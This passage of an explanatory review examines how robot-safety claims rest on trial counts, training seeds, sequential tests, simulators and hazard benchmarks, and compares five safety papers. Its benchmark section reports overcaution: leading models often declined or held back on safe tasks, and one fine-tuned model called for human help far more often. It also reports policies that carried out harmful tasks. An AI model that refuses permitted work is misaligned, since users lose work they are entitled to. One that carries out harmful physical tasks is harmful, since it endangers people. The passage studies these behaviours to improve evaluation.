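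Random assignment can show which of two policies is safer, but not how often the robot will hurt someone, which a customer also wants to know. Bose and Kuang warn that an absolute success rate depends, to an unknown degree, on the state of the world during testing. The same applies to a failure rate. An upper bound of 5.8 percent from 50 trials in one week applies to that week's floor, lighting and battery conditions, and the robot may fail more often when they change.

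### One policy or the method that trained it

Many papers claim that a training method produces safe policies but test only one policy it produced. Training starts from random network parameters and involves further random choices. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently, so researchers learn little about one policy by testing the other, however many trials they run.

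A factory manager about to install a particular policy needs trials of that policy, but a researcher who wants to train a new one with the same method needs to know how results vary across seeds.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in simulation. They trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms, seven of them designed for safety, on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. They then calculated the 95 percent confidence interval around the average final score for each number of seeds. The figures below combine reward and safety cost, averaged over algorithms and tasks.

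| Training seeds | Confidence interval, relative to the average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±90% |
| 3 | ±40% |
| 5 | ±22% |

With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, so the experiment could not rank them. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made their interval narrower than the one from all 20 seeds. A reader who saw only those three runs would have had no reason to doubt it. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results, which gave intervals of about ±5 percent on the easiest tasks and ±30 percent on the hardest.

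Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They ran eight older algorithms on 14 simple environments, about 334,000 times per combination, so they knew almost exactly how good each algorithm was. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often a common kind of 95 percent interval contained the true value. When all environments counted equally, the intervals became reliable only at around 50 to 100 seeds. Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers often use one, three or five.

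The two results are compatible because Tomilin and colleagues measured how fast the intervals narrow on individual tasks, while Jordan and colleagues tested whether intervals for an overall score can be trusted. The three-seed intervals that were too narrow in CRAX are an example of the failure Jordan and colleagues describe.

CRAX makes training with ten seeds practical by running on graphics processors, where one training run of a standard algorithm on a simple task took 13 minutes. Researchers who test on hardware have to do the extra training and also run trials of each resulting policy. Trials of the same policy are correlated because they share that policy's flaws, so three policies with 100 clean trials each are weaker evidence for a training method than 300 independent clean trials would be.

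### Stopping early without fooling oneself

An ordinary statistical test becomes invalid if a team runs 20 trials of each policy, finds no clear result, then runs ten more and tests again. Each extra test is another opportunity for chance to produce a difference. In simulations by Snyder and colleagues, a standard test meant to limit false positives to 5 percent exceeded that rate when they applied it after every trial.

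Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. A robot that collides in 10 percent of trials has a 12 percent chance of completing a set of 20 trials without a collision. If its developers make a small change after each failed set and run another, they have a 48 percent chance of getting a collision-free set within five sets, even if none of the changes helped. A paper that included only the last set would then report 0 collisions in 20 trials.

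Sequential tests account in advance for repeated looks at the results. In STEP, the test that Snyder and colleagues propose, the evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false positive, say 500 trials and 5 percent. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the 500 points at which testing could stop. For each point, it calculates which pairs of success counts would be so unlikely for two equally good policies that the evaluator can stop and name a winner. After every pair of trials, the evaluator checks the counts against this list and either stops or continues. If neither policy qualifies as the winner by the maximum, the test is inconclusive.

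STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. In the towel experiment, one version of the policy succeeded in 56 percent of trials and a longer-trained version in 92 percent. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed, instead of the 50 the researchers ran.

Close comparisons still require many trials. A model called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 percent of trials when distracting objects were rare and in 59 percent when they were more common. After 100 trials in each condition, the STEP result was inconclusive about whether the distractions had made a difference. If those percentages were the true rates, reaching a conclusion would have required allowing up to about 500 trials per condition.

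STEP scores each trial as a success or a failure, which discards information. A robot that drops the plate at the last step gets the same score as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts partial credit. It keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program updates it:

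new X = X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1. The program uses the earlier trials to choose the weight ξ, also between 0 and 1. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when X reaches 20, with a false positive risk of at most 5 percent.

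They applied both tests to data from the Toyota study, which had five hardware tasks and five simulated ones in this comparison.

| Test | Hardware trials needed, of 500 | Simulated trials needed, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

When trials were scored only as success or failure, three of the five hardware comparisons were still undecided after 50 trials per policy, compared with one when partial credit was given. Both tests assume independent trials, so neither corrects for repeated objects or drift in the robot's performance.

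### Why partial credit helps less with collisions

Partial credit reduces the number of trials needed because two robots rarely make exactly the same progress, so nearly every pair of trials adds some evidence. But if a robot scores 1 for a trial without a collision and 0 for a trial with one, both robots score 1 in most pairs. The difference r₁ − r₀ is then zero, and X does not change.

Suppose the old policy collides in 2 percent of trials and the new one never does. Each collision can at most double X. Four doublings bring X only to 16, so reaching 20 takes at least five collisions. At 2 percent, that means an average of 250 trials of each policy. Scoring collisions by severity increases the number of trials needed. A light touch that scores 0.5 instead of 0 multiplies X by at most 1.5, so reaching 20 would take at least eight light touches.

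Researchers could instead score something that varies in every trial, such as the robot's smallest distance from a person. This would probably produce a verdict sooner, but it would answer a different question, because N-SCORE compares averages. If one robot always passes people at 30 cm, and another passes them at 60 cm in 95 percent of trials but hits someone in the other 5 percent, the test would favour the second robot because its average distance is 57 cm.

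Stopping early can also leave a paper with less safety evidence. If a team learns after 19 trials which policy folds towels better, it has reason to stop. But if those trials had no unsafe events, they show only that the better policy's rate of such events is below about 15 percent. A team that wants to make a safety claim has to keep running trials after it knows which policy succeeds more often.

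### What a small experiment can show

Researchers who run few trials can reasonably reply that they are not estimating a failure rate. One successful trial is enough to show that a robot can do something nobody had seen a robot do before. *NoTVLA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision-language models to robots, describes its 20-trial hardware results as "deployment sanity checks" and relies on other evidence for its main claim. It also states that its figures are for single trained policies and do not cover variation between training runs.

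Small experiments are also good at revealing common failures. A failure that occurs in 10 percent of trials has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 trials, compared with 18 percent for a failure that occurs in 1 percent of trials. An engineer may be able to find the cause of a failure from the first video of it.

Jordan and colleagues defend small experiments on more general grounds. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference, 91 percent of the empirical papers compared the performance of algorithms, while about 35 percent included controlled experiments to explain how an algorithm works. They argue that reliable performance comparisons often require more resources than researchers have and do not explain why an algorithm succeeded. Researchers with almost any level of resources can study a well-chosen question about how an algorithm works.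 In the paired lamp trials that Tsai and colleagues propose, for example, a few pairs can show whether a robot takes the cord into account.

A paper can't reliably estimate a safety rate from trials run for another purpose. Engineers looking for failures choose awkward objects and bad lighting, while those trying to show that a task is possible choose conditions in which the robot has a good chance of succeeding. Both are legitimate, but neither set of trials is a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the robot.

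## What do simulations and written tests show about behaviour on hardware?

Simulated trials are cheap, so a team can run thousands of them and vary the rooms and objects freely. That many trials give a precise failure rate for the simulated robot, but the physical robot may fail more often, less often or in different ways.

### Why researchers simulate hazards

Researchers use simulation partly to save money and partly to avoid harm. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, lists common-sense rules that a household robot should follow, such as not leaving broken glass on the floor. Testing that rule with real glass can injure people and damage the robot.

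In a simulator, engineers can also deliberately cause a fault and replay it exactly. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on six simulated tasks. They swapped the roles of two objects in an instruction, made a gripper let go too early and delayed the commands to one arm. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule on the way.

Simulators are least accurate for some of the things that matter most in an accident. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, list the main differences from reality:

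- Contact, collisions and friction are hard to model.
- Engineers cannot measure every friction coefficient or motor delay, so even perfect equations would contain wrong numbers.
- Real sensor readings are noisy and arrive late.
- Textures and lighting look different in real camera images.

A small error in simulated friction may not affect whether a robot gets a cup onto a shelf, because the cup can land anywhere in a wide area. But friction directly affects whether the cup slips out of the gripper on the way, and it also affects braking. If a simulator assumes full braking, the robot that hit the wall on a dusty floor will stop in time in every simulated trial.

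### Finding a failure and estimating a failure rate

Even an inaccurate simulator can help engineers find real failures, because they can test each predicted failure on hardware, and reproducing it once shows that it can happen. The Google DeepMind team used an image generator to add hazards to pictures of a tabletop. A video model then predicted what the robot's cameras would see as the policy moved the robot's two arms. The team chose scenes in which the instruction alone did not reveal the danger. For example, the instruction might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles on the table is unsafe to handle. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples of it on the real robot.

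Estimating a failure rate is harder. The simulator has to be right about how often the robot fails in each situation, and the test has to include each situation as often as it occurs in use. Difficult situations are deliberately more common in tests designed to find failures than in normal use. Tian and colleagues' 82 runs all came from tests with injected faults, so they don't show how often the robot would break a rule in normal use.

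### Six successes in simulation, 47 on the real arm

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates for six published policies. The four tasks were opening a drawer, closing it, putting a plastic eggplant in a sink and putting the eggplant in a basket. Each policy attempted each task 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm. The simulator, SIMPLER, uses replicas of real scenes. For the drawer tasks, the team built a model with the real drawer's exact dimensions and gave it the same background as the real one.

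The table shows some of the largest differences and one close match. Open π0 is an open-source copy of π0, a vision-language-action model.

| Policy and task | Simulated successes, of 50 | Real successes, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Open π0, eggplant into sink | 6 | 47 |
| Open π0, eggplant into basket | 45 | 7 |
| OpenVLA, close drawer | 2 | 46 |
| SuSIE, close drawer | 41 | 13 |
| MiniVLA, open drawer | 30 | 32 |

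The errors go in both directions, so no single correction would fix them, and they can cancel out when results are averaged. Across both eggplant tasks, Open π0 succeeded in 51 percent of simulated trials and 54 percent of real ones. A paper that reported only these averages would make the simulator look much more accurate than it is on each task.

The simulator also ranked some policies wrongly. SuSIE was the best of the six at closing the simulated drawer but fourth on the real arm. Researchers often measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation is 0.94 for opening the drawer and 0.27 for closing it. These figures are imprecise because they cover six policies, but they suggest that a simulator validated on one task may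 not be reliable even for a very similar one.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, but they did not trace the errors to a cause.

AutoEval automates testing on a real arm. One neural network judges whether each trial succeeded, and a learned policy puts the objects back. The results had an average correlation of 0.94 with those of trials run by people. After about eight hours of continuous testing, however, the motors overheated and the success rate began to drift, so the team now rests the arm for 20 minutes every six hours.

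### Learned world models

Researchers can train a world model instead of programming the physics of a simulation. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. Several recent studies found that results from these models closely match those from real tests.

*RoboWorld* (2026) used a world model to repeat the tests behind RoboArena, a public ranking of policies on real robots. The policy chose each action after seeing the latest generated image. Across eight policies, the correlation with the real ranking's scores was 0.989, and the comparison took 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. Its world model received the policy's sequence of actions as an input, which is probably an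 easier test because a badly generated image cannot mislead the policy. In both studies, a general-purpose AI model judged success from the generated images.

The Google DeepMind team compared its video model's predictions with real trials of eight versions of a policy, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) also concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but help to rank policies.

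Simulated failure rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be far too low. Suppose three policies collide in 1, 2 and 3 percent of simulated trials but in 5, 10 and 15 percent of real ones. The correlation is 1, although the real rates are five times the simulated ones. A developer could use this simulator to choose the safest of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy is safe enough to sell.

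These studies also measured task success, which may be easier to predict than safety. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *ManiGuard*. They applied the same safety rules in a simulator and on a physical Franka arm, using scenes that only roughly matched, and the results partly agreed. They conclude that simulation gives useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems.

A simulator that predicts success rates on hardware well may still predict safety violation rates badly, because the two can vary separately. In ManiGuard, two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke a safety rule. Researchers who rely on simulated violation rates therefore need to check those rates, and not only success rates, against hardware.

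### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A team can use a small number of hardware trials to correct a large simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They run some trials twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and use the pairs to measure the simulator's error:

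estimated real score = simulated mean + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a policy has a mean score of 0.84 over thousands of simulated scenes. On the paired trials, it averages 0.70 on the robot and 0.80 in simulation. The estimate is

0.84 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.74

The hardware trials alone would give an estimate of 0.70. The combined estimate is higher because the policy scored 0.80 in the simulated copies of the paired scenes and 0.84 in simulation overall, which suggests that the paired scenes were harder than average. If the team draws all the scenes at random from the same population, the combined estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes it less precise.

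With n pairs and N additional simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

Var(real − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N

With hardware trials alone, the variance of the estimate is Var(real)/n. If N is large, the second term is close to zero, so the method saves hardware trials only if the difference between the paired scores varies less than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each analysis used 60 pairs and either 700 or about 2,100 additional simulated trials. The robot received partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

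| Policy tested | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

A saving of a quarter is useful but modest, and more simulations would not have increased it much. When the team extended the second experiment, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 additional simulated trials because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

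The experiment also met the method's main assumption only approximately. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from a different library than the 120 real ones. If the additional objects were easier or harder to pick up, the estimate would be biased, and the bias would not be detectable from the pairs.

### Why paired trials help less with rare events

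Failures were rare in the last row of the table, where π0 had a mean real score of 0.983 from the three easier positions. There was almost no variation in the real scores for the simulator to predict, so its errors only added noise.

Collisions present the same problem. Let p be the share of real trials with a collision, q the share of simulated trials with one, and b the share of pairs in which both robots collide. If all three are small, then approximately

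Var(real) = p and Var(real − simulated) = p + q − 2b

The method therefore saves trials only if 2b is greater than q, meaning that more than half of the simulated collisions occur in the same pairs as real ones. Suppose the simulated and real robots each collide in 2 percent of trials, but only a quarter of the simulated collisions match a real one. The variance of the difference is then 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the real trials alone. The team would need 50 percent more hardware trials than without the simulator, even though the simulator's collision rate is correct.

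Individual collisions are hard to match in simulation. Badithela and colleagues describe predicting the real outcome from a particular starting position as extremely challenging, partly because repeated real trials from the same position can end differently.

A small set of pairs may also contain no accidents. If the real robot has an accident in 1 percent of trials, there is a 55 percent chance that none will occur in 60 pairs. If the simulation also has none, every difference is zero and the simulator looks perfect. A team that wants to show a very low accident rate still needs hundreds of hardware trials.

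### Written and video tests of hazard judgement

In other tests, an AI model judges a situation from a description, picture or video, without controlling a real or simulated robot. Most of these tests concern semantic safety.

The best-known benchmark is ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it as a large set of questions with text and images. The paper also generates "constitutions", lists of written rules meant to steer a robot's behaviour, and uses the benchmark to compare them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a second version with three parts: injury scenarios in text, injury scenarios in video, and images that test whether a model obeys physical constraints. AI models generated this material from real-world sources, including the ISO standards for industrial robots.

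*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores models on when they detect a danger, because a correct warning can still come too late. Its 438 videos show household robots doing something hazardous, and annotators marked the point of no return in each. A model gets full marks if it raises the alarm after the danger becomes visible and at least 200 milliseconds before that point. Because every video contains a hazard, the test can't measure how often a model would raise false alarms in a home without hazards.

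*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model would do about a danger. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. In the single-image tasks, the model can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. A fully correct answer chooses the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step. GPT-5 graded the explanations and agreed with human experts on about 93 percent of a sample.

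| Model | Single images, fully correct | Sequences, fully correct | Safe sequences where it did not simply proceed | Harmful sequences where it proceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 83.5% |

The two best models almost never complied with a harmful request, but they often held back when the task was safe. RoboBrain, a model built for robots, nearly always proceeded, whether or not the task was safe. Training on similar examples raised one small model's sequence score from 13.1 to 27.4 percent, but it also made the model much more cautious, so that it called for human help in 55.6 percent of the failures it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 percent.

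Some of the tasks depend little on the images. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50.3 percent of the single-image tasks correctly, and 32.3 percent when it was given only the instruction.

The model's answers don't control a robot in any of these tests. A model can correctly recommend keeping a full cup upright but be unable to make a robot arm do it. Its answer also doesn't change the next image, so the tests can't show whether the model would notice and correct its own mistakes. Cui and colleagues plan to add simulated and real robots, but point out that many hazards are too dangerous to stage. For now, a high score is evidence that a model can recognise hazards, which is necessary but not sufficient for a household robot to be safe.

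### Refusal or inability

Tests of a robot's actions have a different problem, because a robot can fail at an unsafe task without refusing it. If it is told to push a fork into a power strip, it may fail just because it is clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates refusal from clumsiness by pairing each unsafe task with safe ones that need similar movements. In the safe versions of the fork task, the robot inserts a harmless object or uses a harmless slot. The benchmark has 51 scenarios, and the main experiment uses ten pairs of tasks.

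The simulator also records how far the robot gets. It counts an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It counts a commitment when the gripper or the object reaches a critical position where completion is imminent, such as the space around the socket, even if the robot has dropped the object. It counts a completion when the robot finishes the task, which in the unsafe version means causing the hazard.

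The table gives the percentages of trials in which the robot attempted, committed to and completed the insertion task. The policies were trained only on demonstrations of safe tasks.

| Policy | Safe version: attempted / committed / completed | Unsafe version: attempted / committed / completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69 / 15 / 12 | 57 / 19 / 11 |
| VLA-Adapter | 77 / 52 / 36 | 68 / 46 / 36 |
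| NORA | 95 / 75 / 39 | 85 / 62 / 34 |
| π0 | 93 / 78 / 47 | 93 / 80 / 44 |

OpenVLA-OFT appears safest only because it is bad at insertion. It completed the dangerous insertion in 11 percent of trials and the harmless one in 12 percent. NORA came closer to causing harm than VLA-Adapter. It committed to the dangerous insertion much more often, and completed it slightly less often only because it was less able to carry it out.

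A policy that refuses unsafe tasks would commit often in the safe version of a task and rarely in the unsafe one. The closest example is an egg-microwaving task, where NORA's commitment rate fell from 48 percent in the safe version to 8 percent in the unsafe one. The drop may not reflect caution, since NORA had never been trained on refusals and the unsafe version may have been harder.

Peng and colleagues found a similar effect in ManiGuard. Policies not trained on the benchmark's tasks seemed safe in 78 to 83 percent of trials, but mostly because they did little. When they engaged with an object, they broke a safety rule in 30 to 54 percent of trials.

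Chen and colleagues then added demonstrations in which the arm approaches a dangerous task and returns to its starting position. In simulation, π0's average completion rate for unsafe tasks fell from 33 to 4 percent, and its commitment rate fell from 61 to 6 percent. Its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36 percent, so a general loss of ability does not explain the drop.

They also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could block dangerous actions. It caught 77 percent of unsafe cases on average and wrongly blocked 10 percent of safe ones. It missed every case of property damage, such as throwing away a valuable object. Each check took about three seconds, so the team ran one only about once every 20 control steps.

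The hardware check used π0 on a Franka arm, with five groups of tasks and 100 trials per instruction. A supervisor stood by with an emergency stop. After training on safe tasks only, the robot completed 46.0 percent of safe trials and 39.6 percent of unsafe ones. After refusal training, it completed 47.4 percent of safe trials and 0.4 percent of unsafe ones, or two out of 500. The effect is large, but the 500 trials covered only five unsafe instructions, so they don't show how the robot would respond to other unsafe instructions.

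The main pattern from simulation held on the real arm, but the rates differed. Before refusal training, π0 completed the unsafe handover to a baby in 67 percent of simulated trials and 82 percent of real ones. It completed the dangerous insertion more often in simulation (44 percent) than on the real arm (25 percent). After refusal training, the handover was among the tasks where unsafe behaviour persisted in simulation, but the real arm never completed it in 100 trials.

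For the real trials, the team replaced the baby with a soft mannequin, disconnected the power strip from the mains and left the cigarette unlit. These stand-ins made the experiment possible, and they should work well as long as the policy reacts to them as it would to the real things. But the mannequin doesn't move or grab as a real baby does. A more perceptive robot might also recognise the mannequin as a doll and hand it a knife, correctly concluding that this would hurt nobody, and the test would count that as a failure.

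## What do eight recent safety papers report when read side by side?

The papers combine theorems, simulations and hardware trials in different ways, so a reader has to work out which of these supports each safety claim. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a robot arm by trial and error, with a recovery policy that takes over when the next action looks dangerous. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves that its filter keeps a robot safe if the robot's equations of motion are known. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) teaches a mobile robot from a mixture of fast and careful human driving. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to an existing vision-language-action model, while *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retrains such models using a learned estimate of the safe set.

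The comparison covers these five papers and leaves out the other three of the eight (SafeDojo, Safe Exploration via Policy Priors and SafeMimic), so every count below is out of five. The selection deliberately spans different methods, so it can show how much reporting varies but not how common any practice is.

| | SEVI, Shithil and Liu | PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues | DexDICE, Seo and colleagues | VLSA, Hu and colleagues | ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi |
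|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety wording in title or abstract | "Safe" in the title; fewer unsafe events | "Provably Safe" in the title | "Zero unsafe-region visitation with high probability", for an ideal solution | "Theoretical guarantees" | "Safety alignment" in the title; lower safety cost |
| Guarantee and main assumption | None claimed | Theorem; the equations of motion are known | Theorem; the policy stays within an estimated safe region | Theorem; the cameras locate and enclose the obstacle correctly | None claimed |
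| Unsafe event | Entering a forbidden region or excess force; force limit not found | Leaving a lane or passing a ceiling | On the robot, an obstacle closer than 0.65 m | Any collision | A safety cost that differs by environment |
| Simulated episodes | 100 per method and task | 10,000 per method and task | 250 per method for the robot task; outcomes not found | 1,600 per method and setting | 600 per environment |
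| Hardware trials | 9 hours of training and 150 final trials per method | None | 10 per method | Two tasks; number of trials not found | None |
| Training runs | 3 on hardware, 5 in simulation | 10 | 5, with one policy tested on the robot | None needed | 3 |
| Interventions | Recovery takeovers plotted for one run; human stops not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found in main text |
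| Uncertainty reported | Standard deviation across runs | 95% intervals across runs, and the worst run | A ± figure for time and violation rate | Not found | Standard deviation across runs, for its own method only |

None of the five gives a useful upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe events. Yun and colleagues come closest, with a 95 percent interval of 100 to 100 percent for the share of safe episodes. The interval has no width because it describes variation between training runs, and all ten runs scored the same. It doesn't mean that the failure rate is exactly zero.

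### Nine hours of mistakes on a real arm

Before each action, SEVI's safety critic, a neural network, estimates the risk of a later violation and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk is too high or the support too weak, the recovery policy takes over until the learning policy proposes an acceptable action. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on 200 recordings in which a person steered the arm away from unsafe situations.

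The hardware task was to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot without touching forbidden parts of the motherboard or pressing too hard. Each of six methods learned the task in three separate three-hour sessions, a total of 54 hours on the robot. A continuous failure counted as one unsafe event, however long it lasted, but if the robot was reset and failed again, that counted as another.

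The learning algorithm averaged 56 unsafe events per session without a filter. It averaged 35 with a filter that considered only predicted risk, and 15 with SEVI. Both filters used the same recovery policy, so the difference between them reflects SEVI's better critic. SEVI also had the highest final success rate, at 83 percent.

Three sessions are enough here to show a difference, though the sample is small. The standard deviations were 4 events for SEVI and 3 for the risk-only filter. If sessions vary roughly as a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 28 events per session for the reduction and about 5 to 25 for SEVI's own average. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SEVI is safer than the risk-only filter, but gives only a rough estimate of how safe SEVI is.

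It is also weak evidence about the finished policy. An average of 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, but nearly all learning methods make more mistakes early on, and the paper doesn't show when the events happened. After each session, the team ran 50 more trials with the final policy and scored them only for success. Counting unsafe events in those 150 trials would have taken no extra robot time. If there had been none, and the trials were independent, that would have put the rate of unsafe events below about 2 percent.

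The result may also depend on familiar surroundings. In a separate test, the critic detected 82 percent of unsafe trajectories under normal conditions, but 57 percent with new distracting objects and cable layouts. All three sessions used the same recovery policy, so they don't show what would happen if another team trained its own.

While learning one USB insertion task in three three-hour sessions, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events per session with SEVI and 35 with a risk-only filter. The paper's abstract is close to this evidence. It gives the reduction as 13.4 to 57.1 percent, which includes the weakest result, from a simulated task, as well as the strongest. Shithil and Liu also state twice that the method doesn't guarantee zero violations.

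### Ten thousand clean episodes

PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, does not need to calculate a safe set in advance. At every step, its filter simulates what a backup policy would do from the robot's current state over the next second or two. The backup policy has to reach a small region, such as a steady hover, where a simple controller is proven to keep the robot safe. The filter then changes the proposed command as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy can still reach this region.

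The backup policy can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it, because the filter simulates the policy and permits fewer manoeuvres if it is bad at escaping. Yun and colleagues use this approach to handle ten state variables without verifying a learned barrier.

In both test tasks, the route the robot is told to follow crosses a safety limit. In one, a simulated vehicle follows a route that swings 2.5 m to each side, but its lane ends at 1.8 m. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. This is good experimental design because a policy can't score well on safety just by following the route.

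The team trained ten policies for each task and ran 1,000 episodes with each policy. All 10,000 episodes in each task were safe. The table compares PS2-RL with three methods that have no proof.

| Method | Safe lane-keeping episodes | Typical sideways error | Safe quadrotor episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% |
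| Cost budget of zero | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% |

In the lane-keeping task, PS2-RL and the policy trained with a large penalty both completed ten thousand episodes without a failure, although the large-penalty policy follows the route less closely. These results therefore don't show that only PS2-RL has a safety proof. That proof covers even untested starting states, provided the backup policy can escape from them. A policy trained with only a penalty has no such guarantee and may fail in the next state it meets. On the quadrotor task, the large-penalty policies did fail occasionally, though never by more than 4 mm.

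PS2-RL reports no failures in 1,000 episodes for each of ten policies. At 95 percent confidence, that puts the failure rate below 0.3 percent for any one of these policies and below 0.03 percent for their average. For someone who plans to train an eleventh policy, however, the sample size is only ten. Based on the trials alone, up to 26 percent of training runs could produce a policy that sometimes fails.

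The theorem fills that last gap because it holds for any policy as long as the filter is running. With the filter switched off, one trained quadrotor policy broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 49 cm. When the team added the filter to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the flying was less accurate. Yun and colleagues explain that "provably safe" in the title describes a policy together with its filter.

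Episode length also affects what the count means. A quadrotor episode lasts 2.1 seconds, so 10,000 of them add up to 5.9 hours of flight. Even if no ceiling violations occur in that time, the true rate could still be about one every two hours, assuming violations occur at a constant rate.

The largest gap is between the simulator and a physical machine. The simulated robots obey the same equations that the filter uses to predict their behavior, so the episodes test the software and the effect of acting at intervals, but not how accurately the equations describe a physical robot. Yun and colleagues state this assumption clearly and list uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and hardware tests as future work.

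A fair summary of the quadrotor experiment would be: "With the filter running in a simulator that matched its equations, ten policies stayed below a 3 m ceiling in 1,000 two-second loops each. At 95 percent confidence, any one policy's failure rate under these conditions is at most 0.3 percent." The paper can state its theorem as a separate claim: if the equations are right and the robot starts where the backup policy can save it, it will stay safe.

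### Ten real trials and 250 without a published result

DexDICE learns from two kinds of demonstration. For the robot experiment, one operator recorded ten fast and possibly unsafe drives, ten slow and safe ones, and 94 others. The method imitates the fast drives only where the robot's situation and action resemble something in the safe drives. It aims to copy the limits of the safe drives but not their slow speed.

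Seo and colleagues tested five methods on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in an average of 16.9 seconds, and never came within 0.65 m of an obstacle. A policy that imitated only the safe drives took 36.0 seconds and succeeded in eight trials. It also spent 3.8 percent of its time too close to obstacles, so safe demonstrations alone didn't produce a safe policy.

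Ten trials without a violation give an upper bound of 25.9 percent on the share of trials with a violation. The robot checked its distance ten times a second, so the trials produced about 1,690 readings without a violation. These readings are not independent, because those a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and the ten trajectories were very similar to one another. They therefore don't justify the bound of 0.18 percent that 1,690 independent readings would give.

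The closest competitor, an older method called DemoDICE, reached the goal in eight trials and ran out of time in the other two. If the two methods were equally reliable, both failures would occur in DemoDICE's trials by chance about 24 percent of the time. DemoDICE also spent 0.7 percent of its time too close to an obstacle. The paper doesn't report how many of DemoDICE's ten trials contributed to that figure. If at least four did, the difference from DexDICE's zero would be significant at the 5 percent level.

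Before the hardware trials, the team ran 250 simulated trials per method, 50 for each of five trained policies. The simulator matched the arena's layout and the robot's measured response to commands, and each trial started from a slightly different position. The team used these trials to check whether a policy was sensible enough to try on the robot. The paper describes the simulated trials in detail but does not report their results.

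If those outcomes showed no failures in all 250 trials, the upper bound on the simulated failure rate would be 1.2 percent, treating the trials as independent. If some trials failed, readers could see whether the five policies differed. The robot ran only one policy per method, and that policy had already passed the simulated check. Without the results for the other four, readers can't tell whether it was typical or the best of five.

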